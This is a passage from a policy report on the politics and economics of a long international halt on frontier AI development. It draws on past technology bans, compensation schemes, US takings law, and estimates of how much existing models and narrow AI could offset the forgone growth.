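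Gene editing, which lets breeders make small changes to a plant's own DNA, brought new pressure to loosen the EU's rules on GM crops. Scientists developed the best-known method, CRISPR, in 2012. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fell under the old GM rules. Plant breeders, the main farm lobby and scientists at more than a hundred research institutes then campaigned for an exemption. In December 2025 negotiators agreed that most of those rules should not apply to plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, unless the plants were engineered to tolerate herbicides.

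The campaign succeeded by arguing that the ban was not meant to cover the new plants. Developers under a halt could make a similar argument. If someone found a way to build capable general-purpose systems that did not look much like today's models, companies would have a strong incentive to call them a different technology.

### Supersonic flight

Aircraft that fly faster than sound produce a loud boom along their whole path. In 1964 the US government tested how the public would react by sending fighter jets over Oklahoma City for six months, up to eight times a day. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land two years later.

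Few organised groups opposed the ban over the next forty years. Boeing had already given up on its supersonic airliner, and the Anglo-French Concorde flew only a few transatlantic routes until 2003. Most passengers probably never thought about the hours they might have saved between New York and Los Angeles.

The main company that later pressed for repeal, Boom Supersonic, was not founded until 2014. In early 2025 its test aircraft broke the sound barrier at a height and speed that make the boom bend upwards before it reaches the ground. In June President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban within 180 days and to replace it with a noise limit.

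New companies can fight a ban that their predecessors accepted, as Boom did with the ban on supersonic flight over land. But Boom could raise money for an aircraft meant partly for ocean routes, and could test it over the Californian desert with official permission. A start-up under an AI halt would have no legal way to show that its more capable model was safe, because training the model would itself be an offence.

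### What brought the bans down

Seven of these decisions ended or loosened a ban. The next table gives a judgment on what did the work in each.

| Decision | Accumulated loss | Sudden shock | New government | New use or technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling, 2008 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sweden, 2010 | No | No | Yes | Partly, as low-carbon power |
| South Australia, 2020 | Partly | No | Yes | No |
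| Belgium, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand, 2025 | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| US supersonic flight, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU gene-edited plants, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |

A change of government is the factor that comes up most often, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because governments change every few years in all these countries, so almost any decision will come soon after one. Many new governments also left bans in place. Swedish conservatives governed from 1991 to 1994 without reversing the nuclear phase-out, and Merz has not reversed Germany's. A new government seems to matter when it includes a party that already wanted to end the ban.

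In these cases, political parties kept demanding repeal after the companies had lost interest, a possibility that the theory of organised interests tends to leave out. Belgium's liberals and Flemish nationalists went on asking for repeal while Engie prepared to leave. A party can do this with little effort, because repeal is one line in a long programme and may win votes for other reasons. An AI halt could therefore still face pressure for repeal even if the frontier labs disappeared.

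Shocks could strengthen bans as well as weaken them. Chernobyl helped settle Austria's debate over nuclear power, Fukushima led Germany to reverse the longer reactor lifetimes that companies had won in 2010, and Deepwater Horizon stopped drilling that Congress had just made legal. An accident involving an existing AI model during a halt could likewise renew support for the halt when people had begun to forget the danger.

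Whether a ban could be reversed also depended on how much of the industry was left to restart. When the war in Ukraine began, Belgium's newest reactors were still running, so the government only had to let them continue. Germany had already closed most of its fleet. Frontier AI would probably be easier to revive than a reactor, because knowledge and code are easy to store and people could keep running existing models. A treaty that also capped chip production and stopped research would make a restart harder, bringing AI closer to Germany's situation.

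### The course of the pressure

The political theory discussed earlier allows for pressure that fades, pressure that rises with the loss, and pressure that stays low until a shock.

Companies' opposition to a ban often fades. The German nuclear operators fought for ten years, won, lost again within months and later turned down offers of help. The European seed companies and the owners of Zwentendorf also stopped trying. In Austria and Germany, the companies gave up roughly seven to ten years after the decision that went against them, which is at least compatible with the earlier calculation in which pressure peaks after about a decade.

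It is hard to find a case where pressure to end a ban rose steadily. South Australia comes closest, but farmers there could point to their neighbours' harvests, and Anderson's figure appeared only after the election. German opinion turned against the nuclear exit, but most of that change seems to have followed the loss of Russian gas. The costlier bans did not end sooner either. Germany's ban survived while South Australia's less costly one ended, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

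The American drilling ban fits the third course best. It survived years of lobbying, then ended within about three months of the record oil price. Belgium fits in part, since it kept two reactors because of the war but repealed its ban only after an election. The supersonic ban also stood for decades with little opposition, but a technical advance, not a crisis, revived the issue.

In most of these histories, pressure to end the ban fades as companies adapt, though a few politicians or newcomers keep the idea in circulation. The ban becomes vulnerable when a shock makes the missing technology seem urgent. A government could easily mistake the quiet years before the shock for lasting acceptance of the ban.

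### How far the comparison reaches

These ten cases are a hand-picked sample, and someone who chose ten others might reach a different conclusion. The cases are also not independent, because Fukushima and the war in Ukraine each affected several of the nuclear bans. All the countries are rich democracies, so the sample provides no evidence about how China would behave.

The sample probably over-represents bans that people argued about, because there is little to write about when a government drops a technology early and nobody builds it. For instance, most of the countries that began or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up, and few people could name half of them. Restraint may therefore be more common than it appears from the famous cases. But many abandoned technologies would have needed years of spending before they were of any use. AI developers, unlike the designers of nuclear-powered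 aircraft, can sell each new generation of models, which gives them a reason to keep going.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums into those that scientists or officials soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on some genetic engineering, and those that became lasting bans, such as the 1958 pause in nuclear testing. The nuclear example fits imperfectly, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned tests above ground. Several of the bans described here fit neither group because they lasted for decades and then ended.

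The industries subject to earlier bans were far smaller than AI. Before Fukushima, Germany's reactors produced electricity worth about €6 billion a year at wholesale prices. The five largest cloud companies planned to invest more than a hundred times as much in 2026. Companies of that size could perhaps stay in the field and wait for a shock that might end the halt.

Each of these governments, including South Australia on canola and Belgium on reactors, could also end its ban without another country's consent. Relaxing the AI treaty would require both the United States and China to agree, so a shock in one country might not be enough.

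Use of the banned technologies elsewhere makes it unclear whether a worldwide AI halt would face more or less pressure than these bans did. It made the losses more visible, because South Australian farmers could see what Victoria was gaining and Belgians could see the same in France. It also made the losses smaller, because places with bans could import what they didn't produce. Austria imports electricity when its rivers run low, and European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya each year. A worldwide halt would remove both effects, since there would be no country outside it to compare with or buy from.

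## Compensation: whether paying those who lose keeps a ban in place

Governments sometimes keep a ban in place by paying the people who lose from it. The money usually comes from the wealth a policy creates. When a country cuts its tariffs, for example, cheaper goods make most people better off, and the government can tax some of that gain to help workers whose factories close. A halt on frontier AI would produce no such surplus, because its main benefit would be a lower risk of catastrophe, which brings in no revenue.

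That benefit could still be worth more than the losses. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about $100,000 to an American with 40 years left, or $34 trillion for the whole country. American shares would lose $20 trillion in value in McCluskey's median case. But people would not receive the benefit as money, so the government would have to fund compensation from an economy that was poorer than it might have been without the ban.

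Governments pay for safety, including armies, out of ordinary taxes. If the US government borrowed $20 trillion at 4% interest and repaid it over thirty years, it would pay about $1.2 trillion a year, probably more than it now spends on defence. Most of the $20 trillion would go to wealthy people, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares. Congress would surely pay much less and choose carefully whom to pay.

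| Who loses | How the loss develops | Example from earlier estimates | Could payments cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Mostly at once, when they learn of the halt | $20 trillion in American shares | In principle, at great cost |
| Regions | For some years, until other businesses replace the lost revenue | Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion from data centres in 2027 | Yes |
| The general public | Grows every year | 35% of income after 30 years, if growth is one point lower | No |

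The public's loss is the hardest to compensate. If a country earns 100 with a halt but would have earned 135 without one, its government can redistribute the 100 but cannot replace the missing 35. If the halt is worldwide, no richer country outside it could make up the difference.

Redistribution could still help if most of the missing income would have gone to the owners of AI companies, because a modest tax on the rich might then cover a typical household's loss. But it could not give people medicines that had not been discovered.

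### Payments that settled a dispute

Governments and international funds have tried to pay for many kinds of restraint, with mixed results.

| Scheme | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's coal exit | €4.35 billion for two companies, up to €40 billion for regions | Law still in force, western exit brought forward |
| Germany's nuclear exit | €2.4 billion for four companies | Lawsuits ended |
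| Montreal Protocol | More than $4 billion for poorer countries since 1991 | Legal production of the main ozone-destroying gases almost ended |
| US Conservation Reserve Program | Yearly rent for farmers | Area fell by about 40% after 2007, then partly recovered |
| Ecuador's Yasuní plan | $3.6 billion sought, $13 million received | Government dropped it in 2013 |
| Amazon soy moratorium | Little for growers | Most traders left in early 2026 |

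A 2020 law requires Germany to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. The government agreed to compensate the two main producers of lignite, or brown coal. RWE, in the west, gets €2.6 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure* (2023), and LEAG, in the poorer east, gets up to €1.75 billion. The mining regions can receive about nine times as much as the companies to spend on railways, research institutes and new industry.

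Even LEAG's payment mostly covers other people's losses. About €1.2 billion is for workers' costs and new uses for the opencast mines, according to World Energy. Around €550 million replaces LEAG's lost earnings, and the government can adjust that sum for market conditions, carbon prices and the final closing date.

The coal exit has held so far. Germany brought some coal plants back into use when Russian gas ran short in 2022, but in the same year RWE agreed to leave coal by 2030, eight years early, for the same €2.6 billion. The law firm Linklaters (2025) reports that LEAG signed its contract in December 2025. LEAG will close its plants in stages between 2028 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion compensation for early coal plant closures*.

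Carbon prices probably explain much of this success, because they were making lignite less profitable anyway. RWE and LEAG were paid to give up a right that was losing value, while AI companies would be giving up one that might gain value every year.

The political effect of the money for regions is less clear. It helped pay for a railway works in Cottbus that is meant to employ 1,200 people. Yet the Alternative for Germany, which wants to keep coal, won more than 40% of the vote in the Saxon part of the eastern mining region in the 2025 federal election. Voters there had many other reasons to support the party, but the promise of new investment had not secured the region's support for parties that back the coal exit.

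The owners of Germany's nuclear plants waited ten years for compensation. In 2016 the constitutional court ruled that the state owed them some compensation for electricity they could no longer produce and for investments made just before Fukushima. The Swedish company Vattenfall also took Germany to international arbitration. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall, and they dropped their cases. None of them has campaigned to return to nuclear power since, though this is probably more because their reactors were being dismantled than because they were paid.

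The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, is the best case for compensation between countries. India and China stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. In 1999 the fund promised China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out their production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases. Legal production had almost ended by 2010. Some factories in eastern China later secretly made one of the gases until scientists traced it in the atmosphere, so monitoring was still needed despite the payments.

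The fund was cheap because substitutes existed. A refrigerator factory needed new equipment once and could then keep selling refrigerators. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no equivalent substitute, except where existing models or permitted narrow AI could do the same work.

### Payments that fell behind the gain

The US Conservation Reserve Program has paid farmers since 1985 to take fragile land out of production, usually for ten to fifteen years. Farmers had enrolled nearly 37 million acres by 2007, at an average rent of roughly $50 an acre. The price of corn more than tripled, from about $2 a bushel in the 2005 season to nearly $7 in 2012. Many farmers ploughed their land again when their contracts ran out, and by 2021 the programme covered only about 21 million acres. Congress had also lowered the maximum area, so prices were not the only cause. The enrolled area recovered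 somewhat after the government raised the payments in 2021.

Few farmers left in the middle of a contract, because they would have had to repay all the rent they had received, with interest and a penalty. When high crop prices led farmers to leave, they mostly did so at renewal. An AI company bound by a thirty-year contract with similar penalties would have a strong reason to keep it, but a government that renewed payments every five years would have to bargain again at each renewal, after the forgone gain had grown.

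A fixed payment would soon be small compared with the loss from a halt. If the halt lowered growth by one percentage point, a payment that covered the whole income gap in year five would cover only about a seventh of it in year thirty.

Ecuador failed at an earlier stage, when it tried to raise the money. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from it. By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, 0.4% of the target, and Correa abandoned the plan. Each donor could hope that others would pay and could not be sure that a future president would keep the promise, although Ecuador had offered refunds if drilling began.

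Drilling started in 2016, and in a 2023 referendum 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop it, though no international payment was on offer. The government has been slow to close the wells. Still, the vote suggests that people don't always want money in return for giving up an economic gain. Many of these voters cared about the forest and the people who live in it. Voters who believed that frontier AI might kill them could likewise support a halt without being paid.

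Soy growers in the Amazon have objected to a loss that researchers can hardly find. In 2006 the big soy traders agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land, which they later defined as land cleared after July 2008. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) credits the pact with reducing deforestation by 35% in the areas most at risk during its first ten years. The area of soy farmed in the region more than tripled over the life of the pact, mostly on land that farmers had cleared earlier.

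Rausch and colleagues compared the prices farmers received inside and outside the area covered by the soy pact and found no consistent difference. They also calculated that farms already growing soy had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear, less than 1% of the area under soy. WWF-Switzerland funded the work, and its sister organisation in Brazil had defended the pact in court, but a large average loss is unlikely because so little land was affected.

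Growers still complained for years. Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear 20% of their land, as Sá Pessoa (2026) notes in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, but the pact allowed no clearing, and growers received little in return for giving up that right. Rausch and colleagues suspect that much of the opposition came from people who hoped to profit from clearing new land, not from established soy farmers.

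Opponents of the Amazon soy pact won by making it expensive for traders to stay in. Brazil's competition regulator suspended the pact in August 2025, then let it continue until the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025). On January 1, 2026, a Mato Grosso state law took away tax incentives from companies that followed the pact. Four days later the traders' association announced that it was leaving, as Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports. In August the Supreme Court upheld the state laws but also ruled the pact constitutional.

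Compensating growers for their average loss would have cost little, but it might not have saved the pact. Some people stood to gain much more than the average from ending it, and state governments could threaten the traders with much larger financial losses. An AI halt would have the force of law, so no American state could simply penalise companies for obeying it. But a payment based on average losses would also fail to satisfy an investor who bought shares in a dormant AI lab hoping to triple their money.

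### What governments could buy

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for compensating AI companies under a long halt. Supporters of a halt have suggested in online discussions that governments could buy and destroy AI chips, or buy out whole companies, but have said little about prices.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that would reduce companies' losses without paying them compensation. During a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. They would keep earning revenue but could not train anything better. The group regards this as a stopgap until governments can set up rules that allow training again, so it has not shown that the revenue would satisfy companies for decades.

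Buying idle chips would remove one source of pressure, but it would be expensive. The large cloud companies planned to invest $700 billion in 2026, much of it in chips, so the whole stock might cost more than a trillion dollars. Chips lose value quickly, so a government that waited a few years could buy them for much less, but the compute overhang would persist until then.

The price of buying the companies is easier to estimate, because a supporter and an opponent of a bill to take shares in them have each published a valuation. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in June 2026. It would put half the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund without paying for them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that his office valued the fund at $7 trillion. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie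 Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, an opinion piece opposing the bill, puts half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The two figures presumably cover different companies.

A government that bought shares after announcing a halt would pay far less than one that bought them before. After the fall in share prices that McCluskey expects, all the frontier labs together would be worth about $930 billion. But shareholders who expected an offer would hold out for more.

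Government ownership of the labs would stop their shareholders from lobbying, but it would not remove the gain from resuming. The treasury would hold a large asset that became valuable only if the halt ended, which might tempt a finance minister with a budget deficit to end it. A public fund that already existed when the halt began could make the lost income more visible to the public. Sanders's office says its fund could pay every American $1,000 a year. If a halt cut that dividend, people who would never have noticed slower growth would notice the smaller payment.

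Yearly payments have a political advantage over a lump sum because they give companies a reason to defend the halt. A company paid only while the halt lasts would lose that income if the halt ended, whereas a company that has already received a lump sum can campaign to end the halt without risking its compensation.

How long compensation works depends on how fast the expected profit from resuming development grows. Suppose a company receives $1 billion a year in compensation and could expect $500 million a year in profit if development resumed. If that expected profit grows by 10% a year, resuming becomes the better option after about seven years. The government could also raise the compensation by 10% a year, but by year thirty it would be paying this one company more than $17 billion a year.

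Tying the rent to an index would avoid overpaying at first and underpaying later, provided someone could find the right index. LEAG's formula can use carbon prices because traders set them every day, but no market sets a price for the profits of an AI model that nobody has built. National income would be a poor guide because it would omit the growth that the halt prevented. The share price of a dormant lab would reflect what investors hoped to gain from resuming, but it would also jump whenever the halt seemed likely to collapse, increasing the government's payments. An expert panel could estimate the missing profits instead, but companies would lobby the panel.

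Chip makers and large cloud companies would also need paying, because they would bear most of the lasting loss and would probably keep lobbying for longer than the labs.

Compensating researchers would cost much less. Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would cost $5 billion a year. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests giving staff paid leave during a pause and paying them in cash instead of shares in future profits, so that they would lose little of their pay if their company stopped.

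There is some evidence that paying scientists works. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments and Japan paid tens of thousands of its former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that those with Western grants were less willing to consider working for countries such as North Korea. Such payments would help mainly against secret AI projects and would do little to reduce pressure from investors or voters.

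### What American law might require

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". What the government would owe AI companies depends on whether it seized their property or only restricted its use.

If the government seized chips, it would almost certainly have to pay their market value. Scher and colleagues mention seizure as one way to bring American chips under control, but the agreement they propose does not require public ownership. Large data centres could stay in private hands under inspection, and owners of smaller groups of chips could move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

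A ban on training would probably cost the government much less. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that courts treat a rule as a taking if it removes all economic use of a property. Otherwise they weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and whether it resembled an ordinary seizure. Companies could still earn money from their chips and existing models under a halt, so they would have trouble proving a total loss. Courts have also let governments act without paying compensation in emergencies and given states more freedom to protect public health.

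Older cases favour the government too. Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol in 1881, and a brewer named Peter Mugler complained that his brewery had lost three-quarters of its value. The Supreme Court ruled in 1887 that the state owed him nothing. A closer comparison is the 2024 law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, recounts TikTok's claim that this was an unlawful taking. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in December 2024, partly because ByteDance could sell the business. An AI lab would have more trouble finding a buyer, since nobody else could train frontier models either.

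Compensation might even depend on what the government did with seized chips. Merrill, in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, argues that courts should pay more attention to whether the government took property “for public use”, in the Constitution's words. On that reading, a government that ran seized chips as a public cloud might owe more than one that destroyed them as dangerous.

Companies could bring a separate claim over inspections. The draft agreement requires developers to show their training code and data to inspectors before any medium-sized training run, and gives China a role in approving the run. Courts have treated trade secrets, which AI companies rely on heavily, as property since 1984. Musser writes about laws that make companies publish information, not about a halt, but his main advice would apply to both. He recommends that a law let companies bring claims to an arbitrator,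 because a court is then less likely to strike down the whole law. A federal appeals court threw out a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that had no such procedure.

American courts usually award the market value of what the government took and leave out the profits an owner hoped to make later. Most of what a lab would lose under a halt is future profit, so the minimum compensation the Constitution requires may be far less than it would take to keep companies from opposing the halt. Foreign investors might also sue under investment treaties, as Vattenfall did, unless the halt agreement ruled that out. China's leaders would face no comparable challenge in their own courts.

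### Paying those who created the danger

Many people would object to any payment, arguing that AI companies chose to build something that might kill everyone and should not profit from being stopped. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, already opposes public support for the industry on other grounds. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts federal investments, tax credits and export help as a bailout that has begun before any crash. Some critics of AI companies would instead make the companies insure everyone else against the risk.

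Britain's abolition of slavery is the most uncomfortable precedent. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, to compensate slave owners, and the enslaved people received nothing. The money made abolition easier to pass, but few people today think it went to the right people. Someone who believes a halt would prevent extinction may accept an unjust payment to get one, but a government would still have to defend it to voters who dislike the AI industry.

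Payment can also encourage the thing it is meant to stop. In the 2000s, a United Nations scheme let factories, mostly in China and India, sell carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants. The credits were worth many times what it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it to earn more credits. In 1984, the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro described the same problem with land, where owners who expect full compensation build too much on property that the government may later take.

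AI companies that expected a buyout might likewise order more chips while a halt was under negotiation. Governments could prevent this by paying only for what companies owned on some earlier date, much as the soy traders set July 2008 as their cutoff for cleared land. Governments would have to choose this date before investors began to take a halt seriously, but few politicians would see a need for it that early.

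Governments could also avoid much of the anger over compensation by paying workers and local authorities first. Giving Loudoun County all the revenue it expects from data centres in 2027, each year for a decade, would cost $13 billion, less than 0.1% of the $20 trillion that shareholders might lose. Voters would probably accept that more easily than paying OpenAI, though the best-funded opponents of the halt would receive nothing.

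## Permitted narrow AI and existing models: how much of the loss they could make up

AI that the halt still allowed might replace some of the income that compensation cannot. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building narrow ones. This would help less the more AI's value comes from models that are both general and new.

### What could continue

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that "tool AI" could provide most of what people want from AI. He thinks AI is most dangerous when a single system is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. He would ban that combination and encourage tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at its task but can do little else. A self-driving car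 acts by itself, but only on roads.

The best general models of late 2026 fit this definition poorly, because people already leave them to work alone for hours. A strict tool-AI rule might therefore take away something users already have. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep those models, since it mainly restricts the training of new ones.

The draft lets the coalition exempt new narrow systems in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempted project could train above the 10^24 FLOP limit under supervision, or could expect approval for a smaller run that inspectors would otherwise have to consider case by case.

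These exceptions matter because some narrow models are already large. Figures from developers and estimates by the research group Epoch AI give roughly these amounts for four well-known biology models.

| Model | What it does | Computation used in training | Rule in the draft without an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicts protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | No oversight |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicts how proteins bind to other molecules | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve |
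| ESM3 (2024) | Designs new proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Analyses and writes DNA | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Narrow AI in biology would stop near its 2024 level if the coalition granted exemptions sparingly. If it granted them freely, inspectors would have to make sure that no model presented as medical was actually a general one.

Carlsmith doubts that permitted AI can ease the trade-off as much as its supporters hope. One difficulty is that many valuable jobs require a wide range of abilities. An assistant would need most of the abilities of a general model to read the research on a disease, plan a trial, write to hospitals and notice when the data look wrong.

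### Gains from existing models

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour, assuming the economy fully adopted them over ten years and they never improved. It based this on 100,000 conversations with its model Claude, using Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without help. In January 2026 the company accounted for tasks at which Claude fails, which cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

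Even the lower range would leave output per hour 10 to 13% higher after ten years. That is close to the gain of about 9% that the consulting experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* imply if models stopped improving. Both estimates are probably too low for a halt that began in 2027, because people would keep much better models than those of 2025. But Anthropic's figure assumes that everyone who could use AI does so, and it relies on Claude's guesses about how long work takes.

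Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a McKinsey survey published that August, 37% of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. If most firms have yet to learn how to use existing models, productivity could keep rising for years after a freeze. But they may instead be waiting for models that make fewer mistakes, in which case a halt would leave many of them waiting indefinitely.

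In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that if AI progress stopped today, the next twenty years would still bring a change on the scale of the internet. He thinks companies have barely begun to build software and businesses around existing models.

The internet raised economic growth only temporarily. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. Growth then rose to nearly 3% a year for about a decade, while firms adopted computers and the internet, before falling back to roughly its old rate. A similar boom from existing models would make the first ten years of a halt much easier to bear than the next twenty.

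### Gains from new narrow AI

Narrow AI has its best record in biology. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment can take months or years. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can outperform earlier methods at an important scientific task, although better knowledge of proteins does not remove the need for long clinical trials.

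Driverless cars have produced a benefit that people can see for themselves. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Around 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If the same reduction held for fatal crashes nationwide, driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

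The economic gains from narrow AI are less impressive. Suppose about 3% of American workers drive for a living and earn average wages. If self-driving vehicles did all of that work, employers would save less than 2% of national income, a one-time gain. Spread over thirty years, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Narrow AI would have to automate dozens of occupations as large as driving to match even the lower forecasts for frontier AI.

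Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a broader version of this argument for Epoch AI in 2025. They expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from speeding up research. By their calculation, research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. They also argue that a system able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too. If they are right, narrow scientific AI could lead to great discoveries without recovering most of the forgone income.

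Their calculation probably understates what research is worth to people, because output statistics barely record longer lives. It also doesn't weaken the case for existing models, which are general enough to help with many kinds of office work. Continued access to those models would therefore matter more for income than new narrow systems would.

Narrow medical AI may matter more politically than broad automation, even though broad automation brings most of the income. When Anthropic surveyed Americans in late 2025, they most often hoped that AI would cure diseases and most often feared that it would take jobs. Narrow medical AI offers the cures without the mass unemployment that broad automation brings. A halt during which narrow AI produced one widely used treatment for Alzheimer's disease might face less public anger than one with an extra half a percentage point of growth, because voters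 would know about the treatment.

McCluskey's model of share prices assumes that robotics would progress about as fast during a pause as without one, because he thinks AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy. If he is right, permitted AI would add far more to growth than automated driving alone, but it would also threaten many more jobs.

### How much of the gap would remain

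In McCluskey's model, permitted AI prevents only part of investors' losses. The S&P 500 falls by 22% at the start of the pause if a quarter of AI's near-term value depends on new frontier training, and by 31% if four-fifths of it does. Even on the more favourable assumption, then, shareholders suffer more than two-thirds of the larger loss. AI companies' revenue falls by only 2% in the first year of the pause in his median case and grows by a third in the second, but shareholders had paid for growth that existing models could not deliver.

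Suppose frontier AI would have added three percentage points to annual growth, and permitted AI supplies two of them. The missing point compounds, so after thirty years the gap in household income is e^(0.01 × 30) − 1, or 35%. Without permitted AI, the gap would be 146%. Replacing two-thirds of the lost growth thus removes about three-quarters of the final gap.

| Contribution of permitted AI | Income gap after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
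|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 82% | 146% |
| 2 points a year throughout | 11% | 22% | 35% |
| 2 points a year for 10 years, then none | 11% | 49% | 101% |

The bottom row is closer to what happened with the internet. In that case, people miss three points of growth a year for thirty years but gain two points a year for ten, so the gap after thirty years is e^(0.9 − 0.2) − 1, or about 101%. If permitted AI added only 1.1 points a year, the middle of Anthropic's revised range, for those ten years, the gap would be about 120%.

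Two points may be too high an estimate of what existing models and narrow AI could add together, though it is hard to know. Permitted AI would make up a larger share of the loss if the loss were small. Existing models might supply most of the gain if frontier AI would have added only one point, but they would supply very little of it if machines could have done nearly all work.

The timing of the loss may matter more than the total. In the bottom row, the gap is modest for ten years and then widens quickly. Voters still could not see the gap, but they would see growth fall. If the economy would have grown by 1.7% a year without any help from AI, growth would drop from 3.7% to 1.7% around the tenth year. People would be used to the higher rate by then, so they might experience the drop as a loss, whereas forgone gains seldom feel like one. Campaigners could blame the halt, and they would be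 largely right. A boom from existing models might therefore delay the pressure to end a halt and then cause it to rise suddenly.

### What the relief would cost

The more AI a halt permitted, the easier the halt would be to end. A company that trained protein models would keep engineers who could run large clusters of chips, and much of their knowledge would apply to general models. Data centres that served existing models would need new chips as demand grew. The AI industry would therefore probably stay interested in resuming frontier work, unlike Germany's reactor owners, who lost interest in restarting their plants once they had begun dismantling them.

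Companies would also use revenue from permitted work to hire lobbyists, who would have reason to ask for a higher limit every year. Each request, such as one to train a larger medical model, might be reasonable, but the coalition could raise the limit to a dangerous level through a series of increases that each looked harmless.

A halt that allowed much less could avoid these problems. If governments closed chip plants and let old chips wear out, few companies would be left to demand a restart or able to resume quickly. But people would also gradually lose existing models, which would probably anger them far more than not getting better ones.

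### Letting AI advance up to a ceiling

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal written partly as a story about the years up to 2040. The plan is to slow frontier AI without stopping it, and so avoid most of the forgone gain. *AI 2040* compares this with Plan S, a shutdown that resembles the MIRI draft.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
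| New general models | Allowed after a temporary pause, up to a ceiling that rises until the mid-2030s | Banned for at least several years |
| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use |
| Growth | About 85% a year by 2032–33, later capped at one doubling a year | A change on the scale of the internet over 20 years |
| Main protection | Open research and inspection of data centres | A ban on training |
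| Superintelligence | 2040 in the story | Only once governments agree that it is safe |

Under Plan A, the United States and China would together raise the ceiling on AI capability until AI could match top human experts at nearly every job, then stop until researchers had solved alignment. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would keep these systems in guarded data centres. The systems would speed up alignment research, cure diseases and do most office work, and the government would pay every citizen a dividend from the proceeds.

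Plan A is poor evidence that permitted AI could make up the loss from a halt, because its gains come from the systems a halt would forbid. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, and Plan A goes well past that point. Plan A's growth figures also depend on the AI Futures Project's view that AI and robots can replace people almost everywhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, supports serious work on the plan but calls its economic forecasts overly optimistic.

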